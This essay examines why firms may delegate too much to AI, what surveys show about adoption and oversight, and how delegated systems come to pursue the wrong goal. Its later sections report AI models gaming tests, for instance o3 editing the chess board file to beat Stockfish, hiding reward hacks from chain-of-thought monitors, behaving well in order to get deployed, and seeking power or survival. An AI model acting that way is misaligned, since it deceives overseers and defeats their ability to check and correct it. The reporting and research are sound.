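Competition can push delegation too far only if the risk from each decision is small or distant, the system is useful to the person who deploys it, and nobody with the power to stop that person is paying attention. The excuse that others will do it anyway also has to be true. That excuse is good for a client choosing a lawyer, who is one of perhaps millions, but much weaker for the head of one of the few laboratories able to train the largest models, whose refusal might delay everyone.

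The argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) depends even less on anyone's intentions. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argues that natural selection operates wherever members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. AI agents meet these conditions, since firms adapt them to different jobs, developers build new ones from old ones, and buyers copy whatever works. In his scenario, people check an agent's output carefully at first. After months without a correction, they stop checking in order to save money. Later they replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals and give the agent a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to delegate this much lose ground to their competitors.

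Hendrycks expects the same process to favour agents with looser rules. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. He calls the resulting traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

How quickly this would happen depends on how often buyers choose again. Suppose looser agents start with 5% of the market, and the ratio of their share to everyone else's grows by 10% each time customers renew their contracts. They would reach half the market after 31 renewals, which would take about three decades with annual contracts and two and a half years with monthly ones.

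The conditions imply that some agents will spread faster than others, but not which ones. Hendrycks's own example of selection outside biology is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer in part because it had a reputation for being unstable and vulnerable to attack, so selection in that market favoured the safer product. To predict the opposite for AI agents, Hendrycks has to assume that customers and courts usually miss the harm or notice it too late. He also has to assume that firms and governments do not coordinate, and he acknowledges that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process. His evidence that competition has already eroded safety is the move from programs like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems that their makers do not fully understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but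 buyers never see transparency directly and would care more about an error such as a refund sent to the wrong person.

### Why would anyone deploy an unsafe system?

Carlsmith raises an obvious difficulty for all these arguments, which is that people avoid products they know to be unsafe. If engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air, we would expect people to refuse to fly, not planes to keep crashing. If cleaning robots sometimes killed pet cats, manufacturers would have trouble selling them. Failures can also seriously harm the firms responsible. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company roughly $20 billion directly, and customers cancelled orders worth tens of billions more.

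He answers that the danger lies in systems that look good enough to deploy. Whether people deploy a system depends on what they believe about it and what they stand to gain or lose, and a visibly faulty system puts them off on both counts. But a system can pass every test and still go wrong in situations that no test covered, especially if the world is changing fast and nobody understands how the system works. A system that understood what its testers wanted might even behave well in order to get deployed.

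Carlsmith compares such systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines and plan election campaigns, but they would take power if they got the chance. At first, scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts or a senator falls behind in the polls, which creates pressure to use the chimpanzees, and each success adds to it. As more groups gain access, safety depends less on the caution of the average user than on that of the least careful one.

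The Boeing losses are ambiguous evidence. They show that the penalty for an unsafe product can be enormous, but it came only after Boeing had sold the planes. The risk of such a penalty did not prevent the crashes, presumably because the people in charge did not expect any. Carlsmith treats the strength of competitive pressure as an open empirical question, since drug companies also gain by being first and have not abandoned safety.

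Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, are more confident that the pressure is manageable. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are serious. They collected about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying. In their view, a system has to succeed at less important work before it gets important work, and a robot that shoplifted because its owner asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be taken out of service the same day.

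Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the need for caution with a sepsis prediction tool sold by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The tool failed, as they would predict, but only after hospitals had started using it on patients. If buyers in such a careful industry can adopt a faulty tool, slow adoption on average does not protect everyone.

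Narayanan and Kapoor find better support in self-driving cars. As of 2025, Waymo had the most cautious approach and the best safety record, and it led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. They believe that safety helped cause each outcome. But the sample is small, and regulators, not customers, took away Cruise's licence. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* concludes from the same industry that companies will cut corners to get to market quickly unless there are adequate regulation and clear standards.

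Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common, with examples from steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories, and say that such races end once regulation makes firms bear the cost of poor safety. So they disagree with Hendrycks mostly about whether institutions will keep up. They have held to this view as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative but still expected the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. This matters for market discipline because buyers need time to learn from one another's failures, and faster adoption would give them less.

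### When safety pays

Askell and colleagues argue that a firm that cared only about profit would invest enough in safety if customers knew how safe each product was and preferred the safer ones, if the firm knew too, and if it expected to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. The firm would also have to bear the costs of unsafe products, through lost sales, a damaged reputation, fines or lawsuits. A brake fault in a Volkswagen can injure a pedestrian who never chose the car, so the threat of lost sales alone would not give the company enough reason to fix it.

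These requirements, and the contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor draw between industries, suggest four conditions for market discipline. Someone must notice the harm. It must come soon enough to affect the people who made the decision. Customers or courts must be able to attribute it to the right firm. It must also be survivable, so that the firm can pay for it and everyone else can respond.

| Failure | Visible? | Prompt? | Attributable? | Survivable? |
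|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social media feeds make people unhappier | Partly | No | Hardly | Yes |
| A purchasing agent slightly favours the wrong suppliers | No | No | Yes, if anyone looks | Yes |
| A powerful AI system escapes human control | Perhaps not | Unclear | Perhaps | Perhaps not |

The social media case comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who contrast it with transport. A crash immediately damages a carmaker's reputation, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect users. Meanwhile, TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendations in their own feeds. The four self-driving car companies and the companies that run these feeds all faced pressure from rivals, but they differed mainly in how easily people could trace the harm.

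The two retailers show how much attribution can matter. Suppose skipping checks causes a serious accident one year in ten, and an accident traced to a retailer costs it 40 million dollars in compensation and lost trade. If people always trace such accidents, the expected penalty is 4 million a year. This lowers the payoffs for skipping from 13 and 6 to 9 and 2, below the corresponding 10 and 3 for checking, so both retailers check. If people trace only one accident in four, the expected penalty is 1 million a year and both retailers skip, even though the technology and the damage are the same.

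Another problem is that a firm cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 billion in harm, the expected harm is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 million, so it would reject a safeguard costing $50 million. Askell and colleagues note that this leads companies to give too little weight to catastrophes, and that the most capable systems are the most likely to cause them. They also warn that a firm that made a sudden leap in AI might gain more from its lead than any later penalty could take away.

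They expect the other conditions to be weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot inspect a large neural network, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and the developers themselves may not know how it will fail. Better measurement could help. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper co-authored by Kapoor and Narayanan which proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. A retailer could then see which of two agents with the same average score behaves strangely more often. But a reliability score would not reveal harm to a supplier unless somebody measured that too.

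### What AI developers have done

The companies that build the strongest models seem a good place to look for competition overriding caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November article for the news outlet Axios based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Those with direct knowledge of what release would mean told Axios they fear executives will choose profit over safety. Anthropic does face commercial pressure, since it has gone public and now has stock market investors to satisfy as well as customers.

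Mills reports decisions that point the other way. An Anthropic spokesperson described delays in the first stage of training a recent model, to allow more security work, and said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither had yet shown how much revenue it would give up. Still, developers under intense competition accepted some delay, which the simplest version of the race model would not predict.

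None of this is a documented case of a rival's progress changing a release decision. Such a case might be a company launching a model early, with tests unfinished, because a competitor was about to announce a similar one. Staff fears about profit are not quite evidence of competitive pressure either, because a company with no competitors might also release a risky model for the money, just as the retailer dropped its refund checks without a rival. The Axios report is good evidence that employees see a conflict between safety and revenue, but weak evidence about what competition adds to it.

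Public statements by the chief executives are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Sam Altman of OpenAI has praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slower pace. A firm in the two retailers' position would want a rule that binds everyone, because it loses by being careful alone. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, reads such warnings as misdirection. In his view, the executives talk as though they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent, even though they are building it. The statements fit both readings, so a company's willingness to make a large sacrifice before its rivals agreed to do the same would be better evidence of its motives.

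Employees are also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use and never sell them. That would remove the pressure to release, but also much of the discipline that customers impose. An outside buyer can compare products, complain or leave, while a company that uses its own model may be the only one to know when it misbehaves. The company would also have strong reasons to give the model more work, since these systems are quickly getting better at AI research. Keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", as the Anthropic spokesperson put it. Unreleased models can still harm outsiders. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to models that their developer had not released.

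## How much valuable work has been handed to AI systems so far?

Published figures for how many firms rely on AI agents run from 6% to 86%, largely because they count different things. A system may be able to do a task that nobody has given it. Among firms that do use the system, one may require a person to approve every action, another may only have someone read the results the next morning, and a third may require approval even though nobody reads what is being approved. If the kitchenware retailer told a survey that it used an AI agent for refunds, readers could not tell from that answer whether a clerk approved each payment, or whether the clerk looked at the photographs first.

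The claim that firms deploy agents before they can verify them depends mostly on how much of the agents' work goes unchecked. Researchers know least about this, and their best measurements are of what agents can do.

### What the systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

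A model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours fails, by definition, at half of the tasks of that length, so a firm that hands it one has to check whether the task was done correctly.

The horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon might really be 12 hours or 62.

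Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ very little in difficulty for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If Fithian is right, recent doublings represent more progress than some earlier ones.

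METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, with worse results. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can recognise success, as with code and mathematics. The systems are therefore strongest at the work that is easiest to check. That is mildly reassuring, but a manager who has seen an agent write excellent code may still trust it to set next season's prices.

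Ordinary work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, requiring success in 80% of cases. The extrapolated horizon for the best models on September 1, 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when comparable models are used, which is still a large gap. An 80% standard is harsh on real work because some requests may be impossible for anyone to fulfill. Even so, a firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares more about the 80% figure than the 50% one, and would probably prefer 99%.

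### How many firms use them

Official statistics give the lowest figures. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that the share of US companies with 250 or more employees using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, compared with 22% of all US businesses. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 20.2% of firms in the countries with data used AI in 2025, compared with 8.7% two years earlier (cited in World Economic Forum, *The autonomy paradox*, 2026). These figures cover AI in general, including systems that only give advice as well as agents that carry out tasks.

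Surveys about agents mostly come from companies that sell AI services, and they differ widely. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Genpact. *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* (Dayanand) covers a Harris poll for the software company Dataiku. HFS Research (2026) graded large companies by how far they had progressed with agents, and the IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026) surveyed retailers.

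| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Genpact | 2,005 executives in 17 industries | 79% have agents in production |
| Dataiku | 800 senior executives | 86% rely on agents for daily workflows |
| HFS Research | 505 decision-makers at the world's 2,000 largest companies | 41% exploring, 39% emerging, 14% scaling, 6% pioneering |
| TCS, January 2026 | More than 800 retail executives in 18 countries | 85% had not begun to implement systems of several agents |

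Genpact's 79% for agents is nearly double the Census Bureau's 42% for AI use at larger US companies, even though agents are only one use of AI. Executives who answer a consultancy's survey probably work for firms that are bigger and keener on AI than the average company with 300 staff. Differing definitions may explain much of the remaining gap. For example, a manufacturer whose only agent matches invoices to purchase orders has an agent in production, but HFS Research could still put it in the "exploring" group.

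Usage records avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to describe their own company. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside software development. Over the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That share counts requests, whether or not Codex produced a usable result, and a tenfold rise can start from a very small share. OpenAI employs most of the researchers and paid the others as contractors for this work.

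### Where the 10% figure comes from

Only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without human involvement, according to the headline of a November 2026 article by Sostav, a Russian marketing news site (*Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*). Sostav took the number from the *TCS Enterprise AI Study*, a second survey that TCS (2026) released the same day. The survey covered 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

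TCS's finding is narrower than the headline. In 10% of these enterprises, agents may carry out decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas". A bank that lets an agent block suspicious card payments on its own, but allows nothing similar elsewhere, falls outside the 10%. The share of large firms that let an agent act alone somewhere must be at least 10% and could be several times higher. Sostav's article includes the qualification in its first paragraph but not in its headline.

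TCS also changes the meaning in its own headline by saying that 10% let AI act "without human oversight". The survey's finding is about approval. A firm can let an agent pay refunds without prior approval and still have a supervisor review a sample each week, which most people would call oversight.

The low figure may reflect a lack of suitable agents as well as caution. Only 9% of the executives said they had agents that could securely coordinate work across the company's applications. A firm without such agents can hardly let AI work freely in several departments, even if its managers accept the risk.

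### Approving without checking

Human approval can overstate human control even when nobody is rubber-stamping. A World Economic Forum article by technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Both make the final choice, but the system has already selected which candidates and suppliers they will look at. A survey would record both companies as keeping a human in the loop. Bader presents these situations as typical but has no data on how often they occur.

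*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions of experience, this rose to more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble.

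If so, approval fell while a useful kind of checking increased. The retailer might see the same change if its clerks stopped pressing "pay" 3,000 times a week and spent that time checking cases that look odd. But people can interrupt only when they notice something, and they usually notice faulty code sooner than a bad stock order.

Each person also has more AI work to oversee. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. Within OpenAI, the median researcher's agents and chatbots produced more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role had a 13-fold increase. People can't increase their reading that much, so they probably read a smaller share of the text. But much of the extra text is probably intermediate work that no one needs to read, so a 50-fold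 increase doesn't mean that 98% of the output goes unchecked. The records don't show which parts people read.

Many software teams keep a human check at the point where mistakes become expensive. Daws (2026) reports in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that agents are among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that people still check the code by hand before it reaches customers. An agent can make a thousand unapproved decisions while producing a change that one engineer then reads. Hardly anyone has measured how closely engineers read these changes.

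### What AI developers delegate

AI developers should be among the first to delegate heavily, because they have the best models, employees who understand them and strong reasons to move quickly. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers still had to approve the code. It compares Google's figure with a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Sonar's figure includes code that AI only assisted with, so Google was probably well ahead of the industry, even allowing for the later date of its figure.

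In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. AI systems completed the other 12% or so on their own. The share of code written by AI therefore gives a very different impression of how much Google delegates than the share of changes that involved a person.

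OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

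In November, OpenAI published a follow-up that measured how uneven the agents' performance was. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Human direction probably explains why the agents could do several days' work, like an intern, in the September results but often failed at shorter tasks in November. A researcher who can help an agent when it gets stuck will get much more out of it than one who has to accept whatever it produces.

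Anthropic has published less that would allow a direct comparison. METR examined the company's research from the inside, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't test this properly. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

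Google, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of its research overall. Both companies could be right, if Anthropic's agents are better or Google's progress depends more on something that agents don't speed up, such as the supply of computing power. A faster pace is also a poor measure of delegation, because a laboratory could double its speed with agents that ask permission at every step, or delegate nearly everything and go no faster.

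### Is money the reason?

Executives' answers loosely fit the economic argument. In the TCS enterprise survey, 84% ranked higher productivity as the leading source of value from AI, and 10% reported an increase in revenue. These answers describe what firms gained rather than why they adopted AI, and a company that bought AI because its competitors had might well give the same ones.

The survey also suggests that firms are not rushing to adopt AI. Security, risk and governance ranked as the leading influence on how and where they deploy it, ahead of cost and speed. Amit Kapur, who runs TCS's AI business, said that such concerns seemed to be holding organisations back, "and rightly so". In 44% of the enterprises, important knowledge remains in employees' heads or in scattered documents, and an agent cannot follow a policy that only one employee knows. In addition, 39% said they were still assessing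 whether AI initiatives were worth their computing costs.

The work firms have chosen to automate so far doesn't show whether they are being careful or only pursuing profit. Capgemini, a consultancy, found that organisations expected to spend 5% of their annual budgets on AI in 2026, up from 3% in 2025, and were favouring functions with well-defined processes and measurable outcomes, according to Computing's *AI adoption accelerates despite fears of an AI winter, says research*. A firm that cared only about profit would start with those functions because the savings are easy to collect, and a careful firm would do the same because the results are easy to check. Their choices will differ more once the easy work runs out, but most large companies are at an early stage, so few have had to choose between profit and caution.

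If profit is the motive, firms are mostly acting on profit they expect rather than profit they have seen. Executives surveyed by Genpact said that, on average, only 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded in the previous two years had delivered the value they expected. Just 15% said their organisations had fully linked AI spending to specific financial results. The most common obstacle, mentioned by 46%, was finding a use for the time that employees saved. Unlike the retailer in the refunds example, which knew what each arrangement cost per case, most of these companies apparently lack such figures. They are going ahead anyway, perhaps out of optimism or a fear of being left behind.

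Saeri and colleagues searched documents from 200 of the world's largest companies to see whether they acknowledged 24 risks from AI. Experts had judged competitive dynamics, a race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety, to be one of the most severe of these risks, but almost none of the companies mentioned it. This is hard to interpret, because a company that felt pressure to cut corners would have good reason not to say so in an annual report. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment. The sample omits several leading AI developers that were not publicly traded at the time.

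At the AI developers, speed seems to matter more than saving on wages. According to Udinmwen, AI researchers are spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, far more than a junior programmer would cost.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a clearer example of a company using AI to cut costs. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna expected the assistant to increase that year's profit by $40 million. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

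By its chief executive's account, Klarna went too far in handing customer service to AI to save money. It corrected itself in a little over a year, without a regulator telling it to. Mistakes in customer service are easier to correct because complaints come quickly and go to the company responsible. If Klarna had put an AI agent in charge of lending instead, the bad loans might have taken years to appear.

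## How does a delegated system come to pursue the wrong thing?

Delegation goes wrong most simply when the goal leaves something out. Klarna put too much weight on cost, which was enough to lower the quality of its customer service even without a defect in its AI assistant. A system can also learn a different goal in training from the one its developers intended. Almost any goal may give a system reason to gather money and access as a means of achieving it.

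### Rewarding part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about L features of the world but can include only J < L of them in the system's objective. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can rise only if another falls. The system changes the world incrementally to raise its score, which is its only connection to what the principal wants.

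Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every feature missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources on a feature the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest level might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which a system that optimises any incomplete objective for long enough will push the principal's welfare below any given level, however low. Choosing the J features more cleverly does not help, because the result holds for every incomplete objective. The main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact.) At least one missing feature must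 also be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the main condition, provided that features contribute separately to value and to resource use, and that increasing any feature always takes a non-negligible amount of resources.

Suppose the kitchenware retailer has ten units of effort to divide between the quality of its refund decisions, q, and their speed, s, so that q + s = 10. The true value of the work is ln q + ln s, so each extra unit of quality or speed adds less value than the one before, and value falls very steeply as either approaches zero. The agent's score depends only on speed.

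| Quality | Speed (the agent's score) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |

Between speeds of 2 and 5, value rises with the score. Managers who ran a pilot over that range would see both increase and might conclude that speed was an excellent proxy. Past 5, value falls as the score rises, but the firm is no worse off than when it started until speed passes 8. By then the agent has made three quarters of the possible gain in its score. Early success is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is good, since it may only show that the firm had too little of what it began to measure.

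In this example value falls without limit as quality disappears, but other cases are milder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website whose value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises only the first two ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others. The total is then 14.1, about 30% below the best, which a website could survive. How much harm an incomplete goal does depends on how bad the neglected features can get, and this can be very bad when a retailer that sells pressure cookers neglects complaints.

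### Repairing an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to make the system leave alone everything its objective doesn't mention. Any gain in the score is then a real gain. But this wouldn't help the retailer, because all ten units of effort are already in use, so speed cannot rise while quality stays at 8. It is also hard to make a system leave many things alone when nobody has written down what they are.

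The principal can instead keep updating the objective, rewarding at each step whichever features currently add the most value for the resources they use. The retailer would stop rewarding speed once it reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this gives steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources, changes things slowly compared with how often people check, and leaves people free to change the objective. If the system might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible state.

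However, updating works only if the managers keep track of quality. They chose speed as a proxy because quality was expensive to measure, so a firm that adopts this remedy still has to pay for some of the verification it was trying to avoid.

Economists had found a similar problem with human employees. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test results may get less of whatever the tests leave out. The best contract may then be a fixed salary, even though the school can measure test results. A fixed salary works because most people put some effort into every part of their job without a bonus, but an AI system that has learned only to raise a score may neglect the parts that don't affect it.

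Another of their ideas, grouping tasks into jobs by how well the employer can measure them, transfers more easily. The retailer could give routine returns to an agent it scores on speed, and injury complaints to a different agent whose decisions people read.

The same conflict can arise within the training of a single model. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often train diagnostic systems with a heavier penalty for misses. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) finds that, in the two applications it examines, engineers would do better to train the model without such a penalty and adjust its predictions afterwards. A classifier has to learn to tell cases apart as well as choose how to label them, and a penalty that improves the labeling can weaken the incentive to learn. Building the goal into training can therefore produce a worse result even when the engineers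 have left nothing out of it.

A faulty goal is more dangerous in a more capable system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score outcomes, regardless of the actions that produce them. In the paper's example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than the useless robot would have produced. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed outcome-based goal tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

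The same paper shows that limiting the system's ability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable, just as the retailer does best if something stops its agent at a speed of 5. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the goal is fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting a faulty objective are benign and that people can typically correct the objective. A firm could also score its agent's actions, for instance by training it to imitate good clerks, but the firm would then give up any method that no clerk had thought of.

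### Goals picked up in training

In these models the system pursues exactly the objective that people wrote for it. Real training specifies the goal less precisely, because developers reward behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward had been correct, but during training an agent that valued keys did as well as one that valued chests. Similarly, if nearly every refund claim with a photograph was genuine last year, the retailer's agent might learn to pay any claim that includes one.

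In reward hacking, by contrast, the fault is in the measure itself. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent scored well if it could see few unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. The systems in these experiments were very simple, but much more capable models also find loopholes. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, describes an advanced model that hacked its reward when asked to repair a small code repository. The researchers could see this in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. They considered manual monitoring the only general remedy available, but doubted that people could keep it up as agents' work became longer and more complex.

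Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. The test shows what these models did with an impossible target, and they might cheat much less with a merely difficult one. But managers do sometimes set targets that nobody can meet, and experiments that give agents a business target come closer to that situation.

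If a model mentions its shortcuts in its reasoning, a firm can catch many of them by reading that reasoning. Training can weaken this check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

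If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then every 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent, became 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while a manager who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, separate from any production model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

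It is less clear whether reward hacking leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about reward hacks, then trained it on the company's own programming tasks. When the model began to hack, misaligned behaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors, increased on all six evaluations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment in 2026 with openly available models. These also learned to hack consistently, but showed severe misalignment in only some tests.

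When the researchers in the repeat experiment added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the model unexpectedly learned to hack while writing reasoning about honestly solving the problem. Unlike in Google's run, nobody had penalised the reasoning for mentioning hacks. A firm could therefore get misleading explanations from an agent even if the agent's developer had avoided Google's mistake.

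### Power as a means to other goals

Some researchers expect AI systems to seek power even when nobody designed them to, because power, including the power to stay switched on, helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence.

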